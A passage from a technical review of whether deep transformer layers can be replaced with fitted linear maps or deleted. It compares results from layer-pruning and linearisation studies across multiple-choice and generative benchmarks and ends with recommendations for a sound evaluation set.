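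The linearised model ended up slightly worse than the control, so the four parts' nonlinearity was still a little useful. The mixture did beat the control, but it keeps the original parts and adds a linear path beside each one, so it can do everything the original can and more. Its better result therefore doesn't support Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear parts are "actively harmful".

The result also depends on the test text. On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction, the linearised model's perplexity was 36.7% above the original's before any fine-tuning, when the only change was the four linear maps. The gap fell to 23.7% after 200 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but had risen to 38.6% by 2,000 steps. Balogh attributes this final gap to the fine-tuning rather than to the maps. Overspecialised training may explain the later rise but not the initial gap. Maps fitted to encyclopaedia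 articles probably work less well on novels. This is consistent with Whipp's stable scores across kinds of text, because Whipp refitted the maps each time.

### Replacing several parts without retraining

Erdogan and colleagues developed Neural Block Linearization, which fits least-squares maps to attention parts, keeps the skip connections, and needs no retraining. They also applied it to whole blocks. The scores are average accuracies on eight reasoning benchmarks for two 32-block models.

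| Number replaced | Mistral-7B, attention only | Mistral-7B, whole blocks | Llama-3.1-8B, attention only | Llama-3.1-8B, whole blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 67.2 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 59.4 | 69.8 | 59.3 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 49.4 | 69.1 | 50.4 |
| 16 | 58.8 | not tested | 62.5 | not tested |

Replacing eight attention parts barely reduces accuracy, whereas replacing eight whole blocks reduces it by about 11 points. The loss from replacing attention parts grows abruptly between 12 and 16 replacements, so extrapolating from the first 12 would have underestimated the effect of the next four. In the 80-block Llama-3.1-70B, 32 replacements do not reduce accuracy, but 54 reduce it from 76.0 to 65.4.

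These results look much better than Salfati's, even for whole blocks. Erdogan and colleagues used about 60 times as many tokens per dimension for their fits, and they selected the blocks most suitable for replacement. Benchmark accuracy is also less sensitive than perplexity, because a model can assign worse probabilities and still get the right answer.

The success with attention doesn't prove that attention is linear. To choose which parts to replace, the method uses canonical correlations, $\rho_i$, which measure how well a linear map can predict each independent direction of the output from the input. It ranks the parts by a bound on the relative error:

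$$\text{relative error} \le \sum_i (1-\rho_i^2)$$

This bound is very loose. If every $\rho_i^2$ were 0.99 at a width of 4,096, the true relative error would be 0.01 and the bound would be 41. It can still be used to rank attention parts, but Erdogan and colleagues compute the correlations with the skip connection included, so an attention part can rank well because its update is small, just as a block can get a linearity score of 0.99 for that reason. When they instead ranked Mistral's attention parts by how little each changed the direction of its input, the average accuracy with up to 12 replacements stayed within 0.6 points of the original method's.

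The results depend on the text used to fit the maps, as they did for Balogh's maps. With eight attention parts of Llama-3.1-8B replaced, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.18 when the maps were fitted on Wikipedia and 9.57 when they were fitted on general web pages.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the maps while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 16 attention parts replaced, this raised average accuracy from 56.8 to 58.2, still well below the original model's 63.6. With 12 replaced, it made almost no difference. The least-squares maps were apparently already close to the best linear maps there, so adapting the other layers seems a more promising way to recover accuracy.

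Re-ranking the remaining parts after each replacement, to account for changes in their inputs, made the results worse for Mistral-7B. The average after 12 replacements was 63.6, compared with 68.3 without re-ranking. The updated ranking tended to choose earlier layers, where an error can affect more of the network. It didn't account for this because it is based only on how well each map fits the part it replaces.

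## Comparing linear replacement with deleting layers

Deleting a block replaces it with the identity, which is one particular linear map, so deletion is a stricter test than linear replacement. It is also easier to run because it needs no fitting. Much of the evidence that deep layers are redundant comes from deletion.

The two tests differ in which part of a block's work they throw away. Let $u$ be the update that a block adds to its input, $\bar u$ its average, and $\hat u$ the best linear prediction of it. For a least-squares map with a constant, the size of the update splits exactly:

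$$\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat u-\bar u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2$$

Deleting a block removes its whole update: the average, the variation that a linear map can predict, and the remainder. Replacing the block with a linear map loses only the remainder. Suppose two blocks both have updates with a mean square of 100. In the first block, 20 comes from the average, 70 from the linearly predictable variation, and 10 from the remainder. In the second, all 100 comes from the remainder. Deletion leaves an error of 100 for either block, while a linear map leaves 10 for the first and 100 for the second.

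### Deleting up to half of a model

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted runs of consecutive blocks from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 blocks. To choose a run of $n$ blocks, they measured the angle between the vector entering the run and the vector leaving it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}$$

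Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the input to block $\ell$ at the last token of a text, the only position whose vector depends on the whole text. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distance over many texts and deleted the run of blocks with the smallest average, because the next block would then receive nearly the same input as in training.

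They tested the shortened models before and after repair training, which they call healing. Healing ran for 5,000 steps on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text and trained only small additions to the feed-forward weights.

Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Accuracy stayed almost flat as they deleted more blocks, then fell abruptly to chance.

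| Model family | Share of blocks deleted when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (first generation) | 20% |

Repair training raised these limits only slightly. In the Qwen models, some groups of consecutive early blocks also had small distances, which probably explains why these models collapsed sooner.

After repair training, the loss on next-token prediction rose slowly and steadily from the start as more blocks were deleted, even through the range where MMLU collapsed. In Llama-2-70B this held up to at least 80% deletion. Without repair, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point as MMLU. The loss and MMLU probably behave differently after repair because a multiple-choice answer changes only when another option scores higher, so a model can get a little worse at predicting every token and still choose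 the same answers.

Gromov and colleagues proposed two explanations for the flat stretch. Either pretraining makes poor use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers store most of the knowledge that these questions require. They then found that deleting any number of layers lowered Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which requires choosing a sensible continuation of a text. MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, though the full model got only about 43% that way, against 69% normally, so its accuracy had less room to fall. They took these results as early evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. If reasoning does depend on the deeper layers, then pretraining makes some use of them, which counts against a strong version of the first explanation.

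### What repair training restores

Repair training makes deletion harder to interpret, because the remaining layers may learn to do what the deleted ones did. Gromov and colleagues think the training mostly fixes the mismatch at the cut. Their evidence comes from testing a simpler rule, which deletes the deepest blocks except the last. This rule quickly pushed MMLU accuracy close to chance without repair, but did about as well as the distance rule after repair.

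If the mismatch is mostly linear, a fitted linear map should fix it without any training. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared linear replacement with deletion followed by repair training on Llama-2-7B, compressed by 25%. The full model averaged 45.3 over ten benchmarks. Deletion with repair training scored 40.9, a least-squares map without training scored 40.7, and a map fitted to match the direction of the activations scored 41.9. The deletion score comes from another paper, so the small differences mean little. Still, a single linear map appears to restore much of what repair training restores on these benchmarks.

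### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, used a similar rule for single blocks. Their Block Influence score is one minus the average cosine similarity between a block's input and output:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i\cdot x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1}\rVert}\right]$$

Deleting the 10 lowest-scoring blocks out of 40 in Llama-2-13B lowered MMLU accuracy from 55.0% to 52.2%. Again, a lot of the damage did not show up in MMLU accuracy. In a version of Llama-2-7B with weights stored at low precision, deleting 9 of 32 blocks left MMLU accuracy at 43%, but perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. In the ordinary version, the score on XSum, a summarisation task, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

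Deep blocks tend to score low on Block Influence partly because of the architecture. Each part of a block normalises its input, so at the start of training the updates have similar sizes at every depth, while their running total keeps growing. If every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the total so far, the total has length $\sqrt m$ after $m$ updates, and the next update has a Block Influence of $1-\sqrt{m/(m+1)}$. That is 0.13 after 3 updates and 0.016 after 31. The deep layers of an untrained network would therefore seem redundant. Men and colleagues gave a more general version of this argument and found the same high similarity between block inputs and outputs in trained models.

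### The final layer

The two tests' results differ most clearly for the last block. Gromov and colleagues found that runs of blocks that included it usually had the largest or nearly the largest angular distance, and concluded that one should never delete it. Men and colleagues measured the damage in Llama-2-7B, using passages from books.

| Deleted from the last block | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
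| Attention part | 7.65 |
| Feed-forward part | 12.35 |
| Whole block | 13.37 |

Almost all the harm comes from losing the feed-forward part. Men and colleagues suggest that this part works as an extension of the output layer.

Mistral 7B's last block is among the easiest to replace with a linear map, which has an R² of 0.93 and raises perplexity by 1.71. Salfati also tried skipping only the block's feed-forward part, which raised perplexity by 3.05, more than replacing the whole block with a linear map did.

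The most natural explanation for why linear replacement works where deletion fails is that the last block makes a large change to its input, and a matrix can reproduce most of that change. This fits with the tuned lens, which needs a learned linear map before the output layer can decode earlier activations properly. Gromov and colleagues suspect that the need for this map is related to the importance of the last block.

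Salfati also replaced the same feed-forward part's output with its average, which raised perplexity by 4.51, more than skipping the part did. On the data used to compute it, the average has a smaller squared error than the zero output that skipping gives, so this is probably another case where the replacement with the smaller error raised perplexity more.

The contrast is based on a few measurements in two different models, and Salfati doesn't report how much deleting Mistral's whole last block would hurt performance. It also may not hold for every model. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that linearising the last block's feed-forward part hurt performance more than linearising any other block's.

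### Whether later layers compute anything new

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used deletion to find out which layers depend on one another. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, skipped one block at a time, and measured how much each later block's update changed:

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - u'_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

Here $u_l$ is the original update of block $l$ and $u'_l$ is its update after the skip. The measure is the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that a rarely used dependence still shows up.

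Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a block in the first half of the model greatly changed the updates made by later blocks, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. But both affected the model's predictions about equally. They then skipped each block only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Blocks in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the output. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use.

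This doesn't mean that a matrix could replace the second half. If the blocks after $k$ don't depend on one another, then each one computes roughly what it would have computed from $h_k$ directly:

$$h_L \approx h_k + u_{k+1}(h_k) + \dots + u_L(h_k)$$

This is a single, very wide layer, which can still be strongly nonlinear. For example, computing exclusive or takes only two ReLU neurons side by side, and each could sit in a different block. The experiment is evidence that the second half does little step-by-step computation, but not that its computation is linear.

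Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that models use more layers on harder problems. They used maths problems of varying difficulty and questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. The average depth of the influential layers didn't increase with difficulty or with the number of steps.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues did use linear maps, but between two models. They trained a map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 blocks, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Training the maps, about 1,300 in all, took 80 GPU-days. Errors were lowest between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model probably spreads the same computation over more layers. This agrees with Yom Din and colleagues' curves for GPT-2 models of different depths, which nearly coincided.

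The diagonal shows where the match is best but doesn't measure how good it is. The error is relative to the length of the whole activation vector, so a new computation in a few low-variance directions would barely affect it. Csordás and colleagues point out that they tested only one pair of models. Even a perfect match wouldn't mean that the large model's layers are linear. If both models apply the same nonlinear function, a linear map can match their activations before and after the function, although no linear map can compute the function.

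The extra layers do seem to help, since depth predicted benchmark scores across 132 open base models even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width. Qwen 3 32B departed from the general pattern. Its early blocks depended little on one another, and it started combining information across tokens only around layer 40.

### Effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned this idea into numbers in December 2025. Effective depth is the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They located it in three ways:

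- where the cosine similarity between a block's update and the running total turns from negative to positive, which suggests that the model has switched from erasing features to strengthening them
- where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum
- where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the model's by more than 30%

They applied these measures to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each size, they compared a base model, an instruction-tuned one, and one that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. The table gives effective depth on GSM8K as a share of the model's layers.

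| Model | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1.5B long reasoning | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 7B base | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 7B long reasoning | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 14B base | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 14B long reasoning | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 32B base | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 32B long reasoning | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Long-reasoning models don't consistently use a larger share of their depth than base models, and that share changes only mildly with model size. Hu and colleagues also compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and problems from AIME, a high-school maths contest, and found that models didn't consistently use more of their depth on harder problems.

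Hu and colleagues' conclusion that models underuse their depth is less secure, because it depends on how they measure effective depth. In the 32B base model, the layers after the effective depth make up 27% of the network by cosine similarity but only 6% by top-five overlap. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For example, the model with a value of 0.07 in the table gets 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME.

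The logit lens also amounts to deleting all the later blocks, so some of the layers counted as effective may only be converting information into a form that the output layer can read. A fitted linear map could do this conversion too, so repeating the measurement with the tuned lens would probably give a smaller effective depth.

### Protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Some predict the next amino acid, but others fill in masked ones or remove noise from a corrupted sequence, so the study also tests whether the pattern depends on next-token training.

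In most families, skipping late blocks had little effect on later computation at other positions, and this pattern was clearer in larger models. Siji and colleagues also tested how well each layer could predict the effects of mutations, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements from the ProteinGym benchmark. They passed each layer's activations through the model's own output layer, which again tests deleting all the later blocks. In the two largest ProGen2 models, the score changed little after about the first half of the network.

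In ESM3, which takes both a protein's sequence and its structure as input, the score was instead nearly flat over the first 60% of layers, and most of the improvement came after that. Over the same 60%, a protein's sequence and its structure produced very similar activations. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert the two kinds of input into a shared form and the later layers do most of the task-specific computation. ProGen3, which activates only some of its weights for each token, followed the usual pattern, but the pattern didn't become sharper in larger models.

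Siji and colleagues trained tuned lenses for these models too, but didn't use them for the mutation scores. Using them there would show whether ESM3's early layers lack the information about mutations or hold it in a form that the output layer can't decode.

### Running both tests on the same layers

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested both deletion and linear replacement on the same layers. They divided four language models into groups of two blocks and removed every combination of up to six groups (four in Qwen3-14B), which produced about 53,000 shortened models. They scored each combination first with the blocks deleted and then with a least-squares map in place of each run of deleted blocks. The map multiplies the output of the last feed-forward part before the run by a matrix $T$, and deletion is the case where $T$ is the identity.

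For each case, the table shows what happens when linear maps replace the groups that are best to delete. The last column gives the best result when the groups are chosen with the maps taken into account.

| Model (original perplexity) | Groups removed | Deleted | Same groups, linear maps | Best groups for linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (26.5) | 6 of 14 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B (32.0) | 4 of 17 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 38.3 |
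| Gemma-3-4B (32.0) | 6 of 17 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (13.7) | 6 of 16 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (15.0) | 4 of 20 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

For the same six groups, the linear maps avoid about half of the increase in loss that deletion causes in Qwen3-1.7B and about a third in Llama-3.1-8B. A good part of what deletion removes is therefore linear, though perplexity with the maps is still about three times as high as in the original models. In two rows the maps do worse than deletion. Deletion is equivalent to using the identity map, which was among the available maps, so better maps exist and the fitting didn't find them. Least squares doesn't minimise perplexity, and Su and colleagues fitted each map as if the rest of the model were intact.

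The tests also give different sets of redundant layers, so a list of redundant layers is specific to the test that produced it. With plain deletion of four or more groups, the best choice was always two or three separate runs, and the best single run had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. With linear maps, the best choice was one or two runs, because one map can make up for the combined effect of a whole run. When Su and colleagues chose layers to suit the maps and then deleted them without maps, perplexity was about four times as high on average.

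The combined results of the two tests narrow down what a group of layers does.

| Deletion | Fitted linear map | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small drop | Small drop | The task barely needs these layers' updates |
| Large drop | Small drop | The layers do necessary work that a matrix can do |
| Large drop | Large drop | The task needs their nonlinearity or their attention, or the fit is poor |
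| Small drop | Large drop | The fit is poor, because the identity already works |

Deletion alone can't distinguish the second row, where Mistral's last block seems to belong, from the third, and linear replacement alone can't distinguish the first row from the second. Also testing the layers' average update as a replacement would show how much of their necessary computation is the same for every input.

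## Choosing the tasks on which the drop is measured

The same linear maps can cause almost no drop on one benchmark and a severe drop on another. Erdogan and colleagues averaged results over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, which hides a large difference between the drops on two of them for Mistral-7B.

| Version of Mistral-7B | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3 | 81.1 |
| 12 whole blocks linear | 55.9 | 43.7 |
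| 16 attention parts linear | 33.0 | 69.4 |

Guessing scores about 25 on both MMLU and HellaSwag. With 12 whole blocks replaced, the model keeps 77% of its margin over guessing on MMLU but only 33% on HellaSwag. With 16 attention parts replaced, it keeps 20% on MMLU and 79% on HellaSwag. Which replacement looks safer therefore depends on the task. This may be because the model usually answers MMLU questions with the letter of an option listed in the prompt, so it needs attention to match letters to answers, while HellaSwag is scored directly on the text of each option.

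Both benchmarks only require the model to choose between given answers. Most of the evidence on tasks where the model has to write its own answer comes from deleting layers.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted about a quarter of the layers from four models. To repair each shortened model, they trained it on the original model's answers to a set of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, this preserved about twice as much generative performance as training on the dataset's own answers.

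They tested the models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, which they call classification, and four generative ones: GSM8K, XSUM, and the Python problem sets HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The table gives the average share of its original score that each model kept when they used Block Influence to choose which layers to delete.

| Model | Classification | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% |
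| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% |

Part of this gap comes from guessing. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, Llama fell from about 34% to 26%, so it kept 77% of its score even though 26% is barely above chance. Subtracting the chance level from every classification score before dividing lowers the average share of its score that Llama keeps from 90% to about 76%. (Adding up the margins above chance over all seven benchmarks before dividing gives 84%, because benchmarks on which the original model barely beats chance then count for less.) Guessing hardly helps on maths or code, so correcting for it narrows the gap between classification and generation but doesn't close it.

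The generative tasks also differ from one another. The same shortened Llama kept 76% of its score on GSM8K and 39% on MBPP+. Deleting only the last two layers left 87% of the GSM8K score but 4% of the score on XSUM, a summarisation task, even after repair training. Summarisation scores fell little in most of the single-layer tests, so which task's score falls most depends on which layers are removed.

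Shrestha and colleagues then tried a more favourable repair, training all the weights of three shortened models on solutions to GSM8K's training problems.

| Model | Layers deleted | GSM8K after fine-tuning | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Before this training, Llama scored 0.9% and Qwen 2.1%. Fine-tuning raised both scores a lot but still left them more than 20 points below the original models' scores, even though the layers deleted from Qwen had seemed to matter least for GSM8K.

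Training can achieve higher scores than these. Training the shortened Llama on general instructions with a low-memory form of LoRA brought it to 60.1% on GSM8K, more than full fine-tuning on GSM8K itself. Reinforcement learning brought a Mistral with seven layers deleted to 28.5%, before further training made it worse. Shrestha and colleagues therefore don't claim that recovery is impossible.

### Small errors in long answers

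The simplest explanation for the gap is that a long answer has more places to go wrong. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of $n$ tokens right with probability

$$p^n, \qquad \text{for example } 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

A 200-token answer is wholly correct only about 13% of the time at 99% accuracy per token, and about 82% of the time at 99.9%. A multiple-choice item needs only one comparison between options, so that difference of 0.9 percentage points per token would hardly affect the score.

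This calculation is crude, because many tokens can vary without making an answer wrong and a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes. But accuracy seems to fall more when answers are longer. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (Song and Zheng, 2026) removed 30% of the feed-forward width of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without repair training. On programming problems that the original model had solved on every attempt, accuracy fell to 65.0% for the half with shorter original answers and to 29.9% for the half with longer ones. Each half had only 14 problems, and the problems with longer answers may also have been harder in other ways.

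Independent slips should also be easy to overcome by trying again. At 13% accuracy per attempt, 32 attempts would produce at least one correct answer 99% of the time. Song and Zheng tested a version of this prediction by randomly discarding the original model's correct answers until its average accuracy matched that of a pruned model. When the pruned model was missing 40% of its feed-forward width, the original model still had at least one correct answer left for 92.1% of the 2026 AIME problems, while the pruned model had one for only 63.3%. The damage was therefore concentrated on certain problems instead of making them all harder by the same factor.

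Deleting layers did more harm. With half their layers deleted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 9.4% of its original coverage and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 5.4%, averaged over four maths and coding benchmarks.

Repetition is another possible explanation, since shortened models often get stuck in loops. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that deleting 10% of Qwen3-8B's layers cut accuracy on the 2024 AIME to nearly zero, while MMLU accuracy declined only gradually. After deleting two layers chosen by Block Influence, they found verbatim loops in all the answers they checked, compared with a tenth of the original model's answers. Fine-tuning removed the loops but didn't restore the accuracy. As the limit on solution length rose, the original model improved steadily and the gap between it and the fine-tuned models widened.

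### Errors in a single token

If the drop came only from small errors adding up across tokens, accuracy on one-token answers should barely fall. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with 200 problems that have single-digit answers, such as $(7+5)-6$. They checked whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability, without having it write out a solution.

Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy, and the layers that mattered here were largely the ones that mattered for GSM8K. With a quarter of the layers deleted, average accuracy across three models fell to 29%. Repair training restored only part of the loss. Llama, one of the less affected models, ended at 50%, down from 60% originally. A model that had become 1% less reliable on every token would have lost about one point.

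The two explanations fit together if the errors fall mainly on a few difficult tokens. Most of the words in a worked solution are easy to predict, but the result of each calculation isn't. Suppose a solution has ten calculations, and deletion lowers the accuracy of each from 99% to 95%. The share of fully correct solutions then falls from about 90% to 60%, even if every other token is correct. Average loss on ordinary text would hardly change, because so few of its tokens are results of calculations.

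The one-token test is harder than a written solution in one respect, because the model has to do both operations in $(7+5)-6$ in one pass through its layers, without writing down the 12. Losing layers may hurt this more than it hurts a single written step, so the test could overstate the damage to each step of a GSM8K solution. But written steps also go wrong. One shortened model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens each laying 6 eggs a day, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364.

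Brackets are a similar weak point in code. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses. In one example, a shortened model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one, which made the program invalid. These errors persisted even after a model with a quarter of its layers deleted was repaired, especially on MBPP+, where the model has to write a function from a description alone.

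A model can make such errors and still write fluent text. In Qwen and Llama, the single-layer deletions that most damaged performance on maths and code left the text largely free of repetition. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral, by contrast, made the model repeat itself much more, but it scored about the same because it gave a valid answer before the repetition began.

Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a publicly released model made by deleting half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, or 49% and 34% of the original model's scores. On the one-digit arithmetic problems, the original model's accuracy was 58%, and guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Pruning reduced accuracy to 13%, and it was still well below the original's after all the training.

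Minitron is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Its developers removed twice as large a share of its layers, chose them by a different method and used different training data. The released version also predates their later training on maths, code and instructions, after which they report better results. Minitron shows that large-scale imitation training doesn't automatically restore these abilities, but not how much a complete training programme could restore.

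### Scoring the same questions in two ways

Classification and generative benchmarks differ in both their questions and their scoring. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of scoring by using three methods to score the same MMLU questions. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two of the methods compare the likelihoods the model assigns to the possible answers. In the third, the model writes text until it reaches a final answer.

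When answers were scored by likelihood, only deleting the earliest layers lowered accuracy much. When the models had to generate their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered it substantially. The questions and the deleted layers were the same, so the scoring method must explain the difference. Song and colleagues attribute it to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long stretches of text. A model that fails to stop, or that gives its answer in an unexpected format, would also lose points under generation, even if it had lost no knowledge. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

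Song and colleagues also compared types of task. On HellaSwag, deleting an early layer lowered Llama's score by up to 30 percentage points, while deleting a later one barely changed it. The pattern was the same for looking up a value in a list of key-value pairs, where deleting one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 80 points. On GSM8K, deleting certain layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 and 35, lowered the score sharply, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones.

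The evidence for that division is weakened by a difference in scoring, since they scored the knowledge and retrieval tasks by likelihood and GSM8K by generation. Their MMLU experiment shows that switching to generation can make deep layers look important even when the questions stay the same. MathQA is a useful check because it consists of maths problems that they scored by likelihood. No single deletion lowered Llama's MathQA score by more than about 8 points, although the losses extended into the middle layers. The layers that matter most for reasoning also vary between models, since Llama's GSM8K score depended most on shallow and middle layers when it wrote out its steps. Scoring the retrieval tasks by generation too would show how much of the division remains.

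### Linear maps on generative tasks

No published study seems to have replaced the whole suffix of a language model with a linear map and then tested it on multi-step written answers. The closest is *ReplaceMe*, in which Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced a run of blocks in the middle of the model with a linear map. They compressed Llama 3 8B by 25% and measured its average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and its perplexity on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

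| Version | Average accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 3.1 |
| Blocks deleted | 58% | 2,217 |
| Least-squares map | 62% | 21.2 |
| Map fitted to match direction | 63% | 15.9 |

The best map keeps about 90% of the accuracy, but its perplexity of 15.9 means that the typical probability of the correct word has fallen from 32% to 6%. The map is still far better than deletion, and the difference is much clearer in perplexity than in accuracy. The drop from deleting layers in the middle of a model therefore probably overstates the drop from replacing them with a linear map.

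Shopkhoev and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on competition maths problems and found only a marginal drop in score. They report the drop relative to the original model's score, so we can learn little from it if the original solved few of the problems.

A linear suffix would probably do worse on long answers, because it also removes all attention after the cut. Salfati's best exit head on Mistral 7B agreed with the full model on 49.4% of tokens. If disagreements were independent, the chance of matching ten tokens in a row would be less than 0.1%. Many of the mismatches could be harmless differences in wording, so a generative test is needed to determine how much they matter. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) generates text through a fitted linear map, but the map connects one model's second-to-last layer to another model's output layer. It therefore mainly tests whether the two models' late activations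 are compatible, rather than whether later layers need nonlinearity.

### A recommended test set

A good test set should include at least one multiple-choice benchmark that the original model answers well above chance. If the original scores $a$, the altered model $a'$ and guessing $g$, the share of real performance that survives is

$$\frac{a'-g}{a-g}.$$

This share becomes unreliable when $a$ is close to $g$, as it was on OpenBookQA, where a different result on one question in a hundred changes the share by 11 points. The raw scores should appear beside the share.

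The same questions can also provide a continuous loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose the correct option falls from 70% to 35% and its nearest rival stays at 20%. Accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.36 to 1.05. In Gromov and colleagues' repaired models, the loss also rose steadily while MMLU accuracy stayed flat. For text, it's worth reporting the loss separately for digits, brackets and other tokens where a single mistake can ruin an answer.

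For multi-step generation, GSM8K is a better starting point than AIME because it has over a thousand test problems. AIME has only 30, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Several attempts per problem show whether correct answers have become rare or have disappeared. Raising the length limit can also change the score. When Song and Zheng doubled it from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, one pruned model gained 7.7 points on AIME, while another stayed below 1%. Scoring some questions by both likelihood and generation, as Song and colleagues did, helps to separate the effect of the task from the effect of having to generate the answer.

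Some of the data should differ from the data used to train the network and to fit the map. On the test questions of SciQ, a science benchmark, Shopkhoev and colleagues got 93% with the original model, 89% with a map fitted on SciQ's training questions, and 86% with a map fitted on general instructions. A researcher who tested only the map fitted on SciQ would underestimate the loss on unfamiliar tasks. For an image classifier, the new data could be photographs from another collection or classes absent from training, where the tunnel lowers accuracy. New classes require two new linear classifiers, one trained on the original network's last hidden layer and the other trained in the same way on the activations at the cut.

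If the altered model gets any extra training, the original needs the same training, as in Whipp's control. Shrestha and colleagues report that the altered Mistral recovered 61% of its GSM8K score after reinforcement learning, but the original model never had that training, so the real recovery is probably smaller.
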